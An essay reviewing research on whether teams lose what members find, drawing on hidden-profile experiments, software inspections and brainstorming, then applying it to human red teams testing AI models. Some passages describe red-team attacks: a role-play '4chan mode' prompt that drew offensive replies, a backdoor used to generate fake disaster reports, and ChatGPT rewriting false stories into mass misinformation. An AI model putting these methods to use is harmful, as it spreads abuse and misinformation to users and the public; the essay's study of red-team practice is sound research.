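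In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which the researchers think could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers caution that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

Real disagreement seems to work better than having members take turns speaking for the alternatives, but the comparison is indirect because the evidence comes from different experiments with different tasks. A plausible reason is that a divided group cannot reach a unanimous decision unless someone changes their mind. In three quarters of Greitemeyer and colleagues' hidden profiles, all three members privately preferred the same wrong option, so they could argue for the others in turn and still keep their original preference.

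### Misremembered facts

In most hidden-profile experiments, researchers take away people's notes before the discussion. Lightle and colleagues calculated how much of the failure in their paid elections could come from poor memory.

In the election where everyone starts out preferring B, A has eight good points, all unshared, and four bad ones, all shared. B has four good points, all shared, and four bad ones, all unshared. Each good point is worth a dollar and each bad point costs fifty cents. If p is the chance that a member remembers a given fact, then the chance s that at least one of the four members remembers a shared fact is 1 − (1 − p)^4. If members tell one another everything they remember, A will on average appear to be worth 8p − 2s dollars and B 4s − 2p dollars. A looks better only if p is greater than 0.6s, which requires each member to remember more than 58% of what they read.

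The students remembered about 33%. At that rate, A would seem worth about $1.05 and B about $2.54. A group of perfectly open and impartial people would therefore choose B, because together they would remember most of the shared facts but only a third of the unshared ones.

In the second experiment, with its shorter list, students remembered 85% of the facts correctly. This time the trouble came from the 13% they misremembered, for example by writing down a bad point as a good one. When someone misremembered a shared fact, the group corrected it 88% of the time. Lightle and colleagues estimate that if groups could have corrected errors about unshared facts as often, their success rate would have risen from 35% to about 67%.

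This suggests that groups discuss shared facts partly for a good reason, which is to sort out whose memory is right. The groups in this experiment also used the joint checklist they filled in, and 93% of them chose the candidate who came out best on it, but the checklist was wrong in places.

However, students were least likely to remember bad points about the candidate they already preferred, and their errors tended to favor that candidate. Lightle and colleagues calculate that the poorer memory for those bad points lowered the groups' performance by at most five or six percentage points.

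Keeping written records is the obvious remedy, and it worked for all 12 groups that kept their sheets. Lightle and colleagues also recommend some duplication of effort, so that a second person can notice when an unshared fact is wrong. A red team's logs should prevent many memory errors, but they won't fix a tester's misunderstanding of what the system did. For that, someone else has to look at what happened or repeat the test.

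### Reasons to keep quiet

All these explanations assume that members want the group to succeed. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero objected in 2004 that most hidden-profile studies take this for granted. People in organisations may also want to look competent, win an argument or earn a promotion, and may choose what to share to serve those goals. A red teamer who competes with colleagues for a bonus might keep a half-finished attack private until it works.

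Toma and Butera reported in 2009 that competition makes groups facing a hidden profile more inclined to confirm what they already believe. Toma, Gilles and Butera then studied how individuals respond, in *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*. Students in France imagined they were police inspectors investigating a car accident with two colleagues. Solving the case would win all three a promotion in the cooperative version, but only one of them in the competitive version. Each student formed a view from misleading clues and then received the missing clues from the fictitious colleagues.

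When the students learned that their colleagues disagreed with them, 14 of the 20 who were competing stuck to their first suspect, compared with 4 of the 20 who were cooperating. When they heard nothing about their colleagues' views, the results were almost identical whether they were competing or cooperating.

A second study added a condition in which the colleagues agreed with the student. When the colleagues disagreed, 45% of cooperating students and 10% of competing students identified the culprit. When they agreed, competing students did better than cooperating students, at 50% to 20%, although this difference could be due to chance. Toma and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's desire to enhance their own standing. Competitors can do this by insisting they are right when others disagree, but have to say something different to stand out when their rivals all agree with them.

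These results limit the case for disagreement as a remedy, since it seems to help people who are working together but may harden the views of people who are not. They are weaker evidence about whether competitors withhold information, because the students were given every missing clue and had none to hide. The studies show how competitors treat other people's information, but not how much of their own they would share. The colleagues and the promotion were also imaginary.

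People may also leave out awkward facts because they want to be liked. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and others in which people exchanged information with a fictitious partner. Participants thought better of a partner who told them things that supported their existing view. Those who received such approval themselves went on to discuss more information of that kind.

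Rewarding the whole group for a good decision removes one reason to compete, but it hasn't been enough to solve hidden profiles. Lightle and colleagues paid every member the same amount for the group's choice, and Greitemeyer and colleagues gave every member the same bonus. A 1998 study by Stewart, Billings and Stasser found that making groups answer to outsiders for their decision did not help either. Changing the group's norms may be more promising. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of independent, critical thought outperformed groups with a norm of consensus.

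### Which explanations compete?

Sampling affects whether a fact comes up, and early preferences affect whether people then give it proper weight. These effects mostly add up. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, compared ordinary groups with an arrangement that removed every obstacle arising from discussion. The arrangement raised the success rate, but some hidden profiles still went unsolved. A remedy that only improves discussion, or only makes individuals more open-minded, is therefore likely to fall short.

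Researchers disagree more about what goes wrong in the discussion. The sampling explanation focuses on shared facts crowding out unshared ones. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that the harm was caused by pooling too little information overall, not by a bias towards shared information. If they are right, a chair who limits talk about shared facts will achieve little unless the group uses the time to bring out more unshared ones. Their result agrees with the meta-analytic finding that information coverage matters more than discussion focus.

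The sharpest disagreement is over whether memory or early preferences better explain why groups fail. Lightle and colleagues argue that groups fail mainly because of how a hidden profile is built, not because they share or process information badly. Their groups succeeded every time when they had their information sheets, although most students initially preferred the wrong candidate. But only 25% of Faulmüller and colleagues' participants succeeded with all the lists in front of them.

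The difference probably comes from the kind of facts each study used. Lightle and colleagues' students knew that every good point was worth one dollar, so they could add up the totals without their prior preferences distorting the result. Faulmüller and colleagues' participants had to decide how much it matters that a professor is helpful to others or won't allow interruptions. If so, written records are enough only when everyone accepts the same way of scoring the evidence.

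In another experiment, Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and their co-workers found that a demonstrable answer reduced the bias in how people evaluated information, but only if they had heard nothing about the other members' preferences. A red team that first agrees on how to rate severity and keeps its members' verdicts private until the evidence is in would address both problems, though none of these experiments tested that combination on a red team.

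### Which remedies have been replicated?

The effect of early preferences is well established, but the evidence for the remedies is weaker. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found the effect in 2003, and Faulmüller and colleagues found it in both of their experiments. In a pilot study by Toma and colleagues, 15 of 20 students stuck to their first suspect.

Telling groups who knows what is one of the best-supported remedies. The 1995 result is consistent with the later experiment on how many members know who the expert is. Greitemeyer and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Schittekatte in which groups discussed unshared facts more evenly once members knew where to look for them. These experiments support the same conclusion but are not exact replications.

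Two experiments found that groups with real disagreement made better decisions, but the experiments were run by overlapping teams of researchers, and the original study by Stasser and Titus found no benefit. The advantage of having one member who favours the right answer is better supported. A 2001 study by Sassenberg, Boos and Klapproth also found it, as did two earlier studies. In those two, however, the lone dissenter had been given every fact and so was unusually well placed to persuade the others.

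Devil's advocacy has one favourable result on decision quality and one null result. The evidence that exchanging facts before preferences helps comes from the 2010 study; earlier instructions had failed to change what groups discussed. Lightle and colleagues were not the first to let groups keep their written information, but they knew of no earlier case in which every group then found the answer.

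## Do teams that look for faults lose what individuals have found?

Software inspection is a closer comparison for AI red teams than the hidden-profile experiments are, because red teams usually submit a list of failures. In an inspection, several people look for faults in a program or design document, first alone and then in a meeting, and produce a list of faults.

Fagan published the best-known version of software inspection at IBM in 1976. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes a meeting of up to two hours in which one reviewer paraphrases the document aloud while the others point out faults. Fagan expected a group to find faults that its members would miss on their own. But inspections take a lot of staff time. A typical release of AT&T's telephone-switching software could need about 1,500 of them, each with four or more people, and Porter and colleagues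 estimate that inspections added ten weeks to one release. In the 1990s researchers began to count what the meetings contributed.

Researchers used two measures, meeting gains and meeting losses. A meeting gain is a fault that the team first finds at the meeting. A meeting loss is a fault that a reviewer had already found alone but that the team did not record at the meeting. Suppose three reviewers arrive with 20 different faults between them and leave with a list of 19, 18 from before the meeting and one new. They have gained one fault and lost two of the original 20, a reporting loss of 10%. Merging their three lists without meeting would have given them all 20. Researchers call people who work separately and have their results merged a nominal group.

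### Measured gains and losses

In Votta's 1993 study of design inspections at AT&T, reviewers first discovered only about 5% of the faults at the meeting, according to McCarthy, Porter and colleagues in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. Somebody already knew about the rest. (McCarthy and colleagues put the number of inspections at 20, whereas Porter and colleagues say 13.) Votta suggested replacing the meeting with "depositions", in which the document's author collects each reviewer's findings separately. He calculated that this would take less effort than a meeting for teams of up to 20 reviewers.

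A later study of over 100 code inspections at the same company seemed to contradict him. The average gain was 33%, though many meetings produced nothing new and some had gains as high as 80%. When McCarthy and colleagues asked developers how they worked, some said they searched for faults before the meeting, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and did not search until the meeting. A team that waits until the meeting to search will have high gains even if its members barely help one another. Field notes from 40% of the inspections showed that only 30% of the gains came from a visible discussion. Many of the others may have come from looking at the code again.

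Measuring losses as well requires a record of what each person found before the team met. Porter, Votta and Basili collected one in an experiment published in 1995. The participants were 48 graduate students, according to *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this line of research, and a repeat experiment used professional developers. Teams of three inspected the specifications for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in one document and 26 in the other, and had planted none of them. Each reviewer searched alone for up to two hours, and the team met a day or two later.

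Students lost 7.2% of the known faults at their meetings and gained 3.9%. Professionals lost 6.7% and gained 5.0%. These look like small losses, but they are shares of all the faults in the documents, most of which nobody on the team had found. Working back from the teams' average results gives the share of their own findings that they lost:

| Share of known faults | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
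| Found by at least one member before the meeting | about 44% | about 28% |
| Lost at the meeting | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Gained at the meeting | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| In the team's final list | about 41% | about 27% |
| Reporting loss | about 16% | about 24% |

So the teams left out roughly a sixth to a quarter of what their members had found, even though they had no reason to prefer one fault to another and met only to collect them. Hidden-profile groups leave out more. The groups choosing a pilot, for example, never mentioned 45% of their unshared facts. The inspection teams may have done better partly because they went through the document requirement by requirement, which gave each reviewer a cue to bring up each fault.

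The researchers offered two explanations for the losses. Colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of a real fault, or the reviewer may have forgotten it or been unable to reconstruct why it was a fault. They warned that losses could be higher in industry, where the meeting often takes place one or two weeks after the reading.

### Faults with only one finder

*A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings* (Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio, 2001) examined which faults teams lose. More than one hundred undergraduates inspected requirements documents, and nominal teams again outperformed real ones. Most of the lost faults were ones that only one member of the team had found.

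That could be true even if meetings were equally likely to lose any fault, because most faults may have had only one finder. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, a study of 31 teams, gives better evidence because it considers the risk of losing a given fault. The more inspectors had found a fault on their own, the less likely the meeting was to lose it. These teams were only making a list, but they showed the same bias towards shared information that Stasser and Titus found.

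In the same study, nominal teams did better at every level of severity, so the faults that real teams lost were not all trivial. However, teams that put more effort into their meetings gained more faults from them.

A red teamer who is the only person to have seen a model misbehave also has nobody to back them up. But unlike most inspectors, they can show colleagues the failure by running the prompt again.

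### A second reading instead of a meeting

Even if meetings lose some findings, they could be worth holding for the new ones. McCarthy and colleagues tested this by comparing a meeting with the same amount of extra time alone. They assigned 21 graduate students to teams of three, which used one of three methods:

- Reviewers read the document without recording any faults, then searched for them together.
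- Reviewers searched alone, then met to collect their faults and look for more.
- Reviewers searched alone twice and never met. The researchers merged their lists.

The teams that never met found 46% of the known faults, compared with 23% for teams whose members searched alone and then met, and 19% for teams that left the search to the meeting. These percentages are rough, because there were only 13 team inspections. The teams that never met also had an advantage, because merging their members' lists ensured that no finding was lost. But the losses at meetings averaged only about 5%, far too little to explain the gap.

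The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers, and the teams without meetings again found the most faults. *A Family of Empirical Studies* traces the difference to the second phase. The teams did about equally well in the first solo search, but a second search turned up more new faults than a meeting did. An industrial study of about 3,000 inspections found that those without meetings were as effective as those with them.

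Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran a similar experiment at the University of Hawaii with 24 groups of three, using a computer system for reviewing software. Groups that met did not find significantly more faults than groups that didn't, and their reviews cost significantly more. However, the groups that met let through fewer false positives (reported faults that turn out not to be faults), and participants preferred to meet. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, reanalysed the Maryland and Hawaii experiments in a common framework and found striking similarities.

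Choosing better reviewers may be the most reliable way to find more faults. In a field experiment at Lucent, researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers and teams across 88 code inspections. Two reviewers found more faults than one, but four found no more than two. How the inspection was organised explained about 2% of the variation in the number of faults, while the code and the presence of particular reviewers explained about half.

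Giving reviewers different jobs helped too. In the experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, some reviewers looked for any fault they could find, some used a general checklist, and others followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. The teams with specialised procedures found the most faults. Their members found more of the kind they were looking for, and as many of the other kinds as other reviewers did. This is mildly reassuring for red teams that give each tester a fixed domain, since a narrow assignment did not stop reviewers from noticing other problems. It is less clear whether testers would report such problems, because the experimenters asked everyone to write down every fault.

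Software inspection resembles AI red teaming more than any other setting with this much evidence. Professionals took part, the faults were real, and each team had to produce a list. The main difference is that all the reviewers read the same document, so a fault missing from the team's list was still on a page in front of everyone. Red teamers each have their own conversations with the model, so if one leaves out a finding, colleagues may never see the evidence for it.

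### Waiting for a turn to speak

Unlike inspectors, who search for faults already in a document, red teamers first have to invent attacks. Research on brainstorming is more relevant to that part of the job. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block found at Yale that nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas combined afterwards, produced about twice as many ideas as groups that worked together. This contradicted Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s and believed that people would have more ideas together than apart. A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed that the loss in productivity was large and grew with group size. Groups also produce fewer good ideas, according to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*.

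Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find the cause of this loss. They considered three possibilities. People might leave the work to others (free riding), fear what others will think of their ideas (evaluation apprehension), or lose ideas because only one person can talk at a time (production blocking).

In the first experiment, some participants expected to be assessed individually and others as a group. Those who expected individual assessment produced more ideas, which is consistent with free riding, but working in a group still greatly reduced the number of ideas. In the second, people working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected others to judge their ideas. If fear of judgement explained the groups' losses, increasing that fear should affect people working alone and people in groups differently, but the third experiment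 found no such difference.

The fourth experiment isolated production blocking. Participants sat in separate rooms, and some could speak only when a set of lights showed that nobody else in their group was talking. These participants produced far fewer ideas than those who could talk whenever they liked, even when they couldn't hear the others. Waiting was enough to cause the loss, without an audience or other people's ideas to distract them. Diehl and Stroebe concluded that blocking accounted for most of the difference between real and nominal groups.

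In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that a delay between having an idea and saying it interrupts the train of thought that would have led to the next one. They tested this by imposing delays on people working alone at computer terminals.

Brainstorming is better evidence about coverage than about reporting loss, because an idea that never occurs to anyone isn't a finding. It also has no step like testing whether an attack works. A red team probably has the same problem with waiting for turns if its members gather around one screen and suggest prompts one at a time, but not if they each have their own session with the model. In a meeting to report findings, people who have written theirs down can wait without losing them. Testers typing into a shared channel wouldn't have to wait their turn and could still build on each other's attacks. *Why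 brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* mentions electronic brainstorming as a technique that can stimulate ideas.

### The evaluator effect

Working apart is most useful if people find different things. Research on usability testing, where evaluators look for features of a product that cause users trouble, suggests that they do. In 1998 Jacobsen, Hertzum and John asked four evaluators to watch the same video recordings of people using a computer program and list the problems they saw. Together they listed 93 problems. All four spotted 20% of them, while 46% appeared on only one list. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the full set, and no problem appeared in all four top tens.

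Hertzum and Jacobsen named this the evaluator effect, and in 2001 they reviewed 11 studies of it. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both had listed, divided by the number at least one had listed. If two people each list ten problems and five are the same, they agree on 5 out of 15, or 33%. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed the disagreement partly to vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem, and recommended using several evaluators.

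Some of the disagreement may come from false alarms. A usability problem has no independent test, so an item on only one list could be a sharp observation or a personal dislike. Usability problems are therefore more comparable to some red-team findings than to others. Two testers who have both run Asha's prompt should agree that it exposes another customer's balance, but they could easily disagree about whether the assistant is pushy about loans.

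The evaluators in the 1998 study had all watched the same recordings. Red teamers usually write their own prompts and see different behaviour, so their lists may overlap even less. Statisticians can use the overlap to estimate how many faults nobody has found. It also matters for reporting, because inspection meetings were most likely to lose faults that only one person had found, and these could make up nearly half of a team's findings.

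Low overlap doesn't always mean useful variety, and people who work apart can also waste time on the same things. Lowry and colleagues (2009) studied novices doing heuristic evaluation, in which reviewers check an interface against a list of design principles. They argue that novices need to see what others are doing to avoid duplicating work. Avoiding duplication has a drawback on a red team, because some duplication is needed for a second person to corroborate a finding.

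### What meetings are good for

The strongest evidence for meetings is about false positives. In the Maryland experiments, teams that never met found the most faults, but they also reported the most things that weren't faults. Merging their members' lists keeps every mistake, and somebody has to check each report. A developer who receives hundreds of doubtful reports may overlook a serious one.

A red team can do much of this checking without a meeting by repeating each attack. But language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a failure that occurs once in 20 attempts can look like a mistake to a colleague who tries it twice. If the team then dropped it from the list, they would repeat the inspectors' error of talking someone out of a real fault. Discussion is more useful for questions that repetition can't settle, such as whether a reply is harmful or how severe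 a failure is.

Meetings might also reveal faults that nobody can see alone. The Maryland researchers searched for such faults and found almost none. One specification had 42 faults. Teams that met found five of them more often than teams that didn't, and only one of these differences was statistically significant. With 42 comparisons, about one significant difference in favour of meetings would be expected by chance.

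This result gives little evidence about partial clues, however, because every reviewer had the whole specification and could in principle have found any fault alone. On the bank team, only Bram saw the assistant copy text from attachments into its notes, so Carla couldn't learn this by rereading her own logs. A second solo search, which worked well for the inspectors, would help only if she happened to test the same behaviour. Merging the four testers' lists wouldn't help either if they had recorded only failures. The team would need to share what the assistant normally does as well as what it does wrong, and someone would have to read those observations side by side.

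## Do AI red teams leave out failures that members know about?

No published experiment appears to have measured how well a human AI red team pools what its members know. Researchers could easily design one in which they record what each tester has found before the team confers and then compare those lists with the team's report, as Porter, Votta and Basili did with software inspectors. The evidence on AI red teams is all indirect and comes from an experiment on people testing alone, two interview studies, a review of past exercises and developers' own accounts.

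In the closest experiment, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) paid online participants to make a small language model write harassing messages. Software scored each reply for harassment and for how much it differed from earlier messages. Some participants earned a bonus that depended only on harassment, while for others it also depended on novelty. According to the draft paper, the novelty bonus pushed people into new areas but made it harder for them to get harassing replies, and their combined score for harm and novelty was lower on average. These results are evidence about where testers look, but not about whether they report what they find, because the participants worked alone and the website recorded every message.

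Interviews come closer to showing how real teams work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, specialist contractors, universities and government projects. More than half had done this work for less than a year. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful output. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so this study is better evidence about research than about how developers test their products.

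Interviews are limited, however, by what each tester knows. A tester can describe a finding that managers rejected, or admit to keeping one back, but not something that a colleague saw and never mentioned. Interviews will therefore tend to reveal disagreements over known failures and miss cases where information goes unshared without anyone noticing, as happens in hidden-profile experiments.

Those experiments study discussions that dwell on what everyone already knows. A known failure can also go unreported because testers never talk to one another, their assignment is too narrow, a manager objects, or the results are secret.

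### No discussion at all

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers. An appendix sorts the 38 by how the organisers ran them:

| Feature | Exercises listed | Listed under neither heading |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 14 individual, 5 in teams | 19 |
| Timing | 11 at separate times, 8 all together | 19 |
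| Target | 21 specific kinds of harm, 5 open-ended | 12 |

Testers worked individually in nearly three quarters of the exercises for which the appendix has an entry on collaboration. Half the exercises have no entry, so solo testing may not be the norm. Feffer and colleagues also worked only from public reports, which they point out may omit conversations at in-person events. People who attack a model separately can still discuss their findings informally.

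One of the five team exercises, in healthcare, had 12 groups of three to five people, about the size of the groups in most hidden-profile experiments. Organisers of a similar event could run the missing experiment with little extra work by asking each member to list failures privately before the group talks.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 45-minute solo sessions in which 20 people tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. Of their 82 attacks, the researchers counted 52 as successful, 16 as failed and 14 as ambiguous. A tester who decides alone what to report could easily leave out the ambiguous attacks, about a sixth of the total, and nobody else would know.

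The sampling explanation could explain a loss like this, because it applies to writing as well as speech. If each tester independently writes up 80% of what they observe, a failure that only one tester has seen has a 20% chance of never reaching the developer, compared with under 1% for a failure that three have seen. Research on biased discussion can't explain the loss, because there is no discussion.

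When testers work separately, the organiser also has to combine their findings, as OpenAI's staff do with outside testers' write-ups. This can be an enormous job. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. Organisers in that position rely on software to pick out the harmful replies. Another interviewee used three automated judges, one of which only looked for harmful words and, he said, was often wrong. With judges like these, a failure can remain in the log without anyone at the organisation reading it, even if the tester who caused it noticed it.

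Human reviewers are also an incomplete solution, because they don't always agree on whether an attack succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. Three reviewers read each conversation in a sample of 1,000 attacks and rated how successful the attacker had been. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

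So people often disagreed about whether an attacker had found anything, even when they could read the whole conversation. Whoever merges a team's findings may reject some that the tester considers real. Talking to the tester could settle some of these cases, but the organiser has to arrange it. In the Anthropic exercise, reviewers could ask questions and exchange examples in a shared chat channel, but Feffer and colleagues list the attackers as working individually.

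Testers can also pool what they know without belonging to a team. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports interviews with people who attack language models, many of whom took ideas from prompts that others had posted online. One had written a blog post that was mostly a collection of other people's examples. Readers of such posts tried the attacks and modified them. A written list that everyone can see and add to may therefore let testers share some of what they would otherwise share in a meeting. But the posts don't show how many attacks people kept to themselves.

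### A narrow assignment

One person interviewed for *Organization Matters* worked at a social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. He and three others each monitored a different set of banned keywords. They met to coordinate, but he said their discussions were "limited to the assigned keywords" and had no broader goal.

The team discussed only a small part of what its members might know because the agenda excluded anything that wasn't on the list. This differs from the bias towards shared facts in hidden-profile experiments, where every fact is relevant to the group's decision and members are free to raise it. Suppose one of the four noticed that the system wrote cheerful comments under posts about a death in the family. No keyword covers that, so the team would have no occasion to discuss it. The interviewee didn't describe an actual failure that went unmentioned,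 so his account shows only how information could be lost.

Groups in the murder-mystery experiment did better when members knew who was responsible for which subject, and this arrangement also gives members that knowledge. If a problem involves a banned word, everybody on the team knows whose job it is to raise it. The assignments probably help only with failures that are on the list.

Long lists like this can still cover only a narrow range of failures. Another interviewee wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. Those tests could miss other failures, such as dangerous medical advice.

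Some instructions go further and tell testers to ignore failures they have seen. Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions Meta gave crowdworkers for a 2021 exercise on offensive language. The workers had to mark whether each chatbot reply was acceptable, but were told to disregard spelling, grammatical and factual errors. A worker who noticed that a polite reply was false would therefore leave out that failure if they followed the instructions.

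Scoring rules can have a similar effect. In one competition in the review, submissions that took more than a set number of conversational turns earned no points, so contestants had little reason to submit a failure that emerged only in a long conversation. By contrast, the instructions for a 2026 exercise with security professionals asked them to focus on severe vulnerabilities but also to document any lesser ones they found. An organiser can add this request in one sentence, and it gives testers permission to report vulnerabilities they might have thought too minor.

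Dataset builders also leave out material when they edit. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees was making a dataset about stigmas. His team collected stigmas by asking people and searching the literature, then kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. The stigmas were topics for test prompts, not observed failures, but the people who suggested the rejected ones knew about something the dataset wouldn't test.

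Anthropic's 2022 exercise is the clearest example of a record that left out known failures. Staff who informally tested the same models found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks. One type was asking a model to play a malicious character. For example, a model produced offensive replies when told to enter "4chan mode", named after a message board known for abuse.

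Ganguli and colleagues disclosed the role-play attacks in their paper and said they planned to document more of the failures later. Someone who used only the released dataset to train or test a model would still have missed the role-play attacks. Whether this counts as reporting loss depends on whether "the report" means the dataset or the paper. Nothing in the account suggests that a discussion went wrong. The dataset held the crowdworkers' attacks, and the staff's attacks came from outside the crowdworker exercise.

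The same dataset had another gap, this one in coverage. The models could write computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that exploited this, such as a request for a program to knock a website offline. They thought more testers with specialist knowledge, or a mention of code in the instructions, might have produced some. Better pooling of information among the crowdworkers would not have helped if none of them had tried such an attack.

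This distinction also matters when a team lacks outside experts. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although some had done so on other projects. One said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. The lack of outside experts isn't evidence of poor pooling, because a team without a chemist has no chemist's knowledge to share. Such a team is likely to have untested suspicions about replies that look dangerous but that no member can assess.

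### Pressure from above

In one of the stories about managers in *Organization Matters*, a contractor's team was testing a weather prediction system. The testers got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors connected to the system and generated fake reports of disasters. The leadership first thought the reports might help promote the product on social media, but then became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the defenders. He said the defenders had no way to fix the problem.

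Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. A tester at a fashion company mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

Timing explains some of this hostility. Eleven of the 17 interviewees said red teaming came after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework and a delay, while managers might welcome the same finding six months earlier.

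Hidden-profile research doesn't explain these cases. Everyone on the weather team knew about the weakness, and the managers were angry because they knew about it too. A better discussion among the testers would have changed nothing. The closest psychological research, on members' own motives, has mostly studied people who compete with one another, not a boss who would prefer not to know. An order to stop testing also reduces coverage, because the team won't find the failures it would have found next.

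Pressure could still make the bias against unshared findings worse. Suppose that testers who expect a hostile reception mention only 10% of what they know instead of 30%. By Stasser and Titus's formula, the chance that a finding comes up then falls from 76% to 34% if all four members of a team know it, and from 30% to 10% if only one does. The shared finding goes from two and a half times as likely to come up as the unshared one to more than three times as likely. These figures are only an illustration, because the formula assumes that members decide independently, which is doubtful when the same boss is watching all of them. But they suggest that a manager who dislikes bad news may hear least about the problems that only one person has noticed.

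Both contractors told interviewers about failures their managers didn't want to hear about. Their accounts are direct evidence that such conflicts happen, but they don't establish how common the conflicts are. The researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The researchers also didn't hear the managers' side. A client might have good reasons to halt an attack on a system connected to real sensors.

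### Confidentiality

Secrecy usually takes effect after a red team has written its report, so the NIST exercise findings that the government kept unpublished don't count as reporting loss. But another developer with a similar model still doesn't learn about them, just as if the team had left them out of its report.

Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find, because the results can be embarrassing or sensitive. They had worked in isolation and thought they would have benefited from comparing methods with others. In *Organization Matters*, two university researchers said that testers like them often take findings straight to regulators. By contrast, an engineer at an e-commerce company said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, to keep customers happy without attracting regulators' attention.

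Confidentiality also helps explain why there is so little evidence. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies do much of their red teaming where outsiders can't observe it. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part. Even a researcher with access would need permission to publish what each tester had found, and companies have more reason to protect that information than any other.

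System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, are the obvious source of information about who was on a red team. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent gave the relevant qualifications of the people who wrote its biosafety prompts. Anthropic's card for its 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports both internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against cyberattacks. These details help readers judge whether the testing was independent. To tell whether the testers pooled their knowledge, readers would also need to know how many there were, what each of them specialised in, and whether they had any contact before or after they wrote up their findings.

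### Discussion biased towards shared facts

The case in the two interview studies that most directly concerns a member sharing something with a team is a success. A contractor needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to attack a model with, but there wasn't enough online. He realised that ChatGPT could rewrite a single false story in many ways, and suggested this to his colleagues. They all adopted the method, and by his account the red team, rather than the defenders, began to lead the exercises.

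One success doesn't show that teams usually pool well, and people are more likely to remember their ideas that caught on. But one would expect a team to pool this kind of knowledge, because the method was complete, his colleagues could see at once that it worked, and it solved a problem they all had. Carla's observation about the bank assistant's notes has none of these advantages.

Another interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. As in the hidden-profile result, what everybody knows crowds out other things, but here it happens before any discussion, by affecting what the red teamers look for. Red teamers who never tried an unfamiliar attack have no finding from it to withhold, so this is a problem of coverage.

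The fashion company's team seems to have had a better arrangement. Its members met every day to divide up the attacks by area, and they reported back after testing. This gives each tester something different to find and lets the others know whom to ask about it. The tester who described the arrangement didn't say whether any findings went unreported.

Red teamers also have a reason to stay silent that hidden-profile experiments don't include, because their findings can be upsetting. The e-commerce engineer said meetings felt slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague presented AI-generated pornography, and much more normal when a woman did. Another tester felt responsible for adding to colleagues' mental harm. Neither described holding a finding back, but people who feel this way may show their colleagues less or describe a disturbing reply in general terms. A colleague who hears only a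 summary can't spot the detail that connects with their own work.

Hidden profiles are therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the documented losses in AI red teams. They would be more likely to arise later, when somebody has to turn many testers' observations into a verdict on the model. Such verdicts increasingly depend on judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, observes that the company's evaluations for its more demanding thresholds, on chemical and biological weapons and on autonomy, have shifted from formal tests to much more impressionistic assessments. The models keep getting top marks on the tests, so Anthropic adds red teaming and trials of how much the model helps people with a task.

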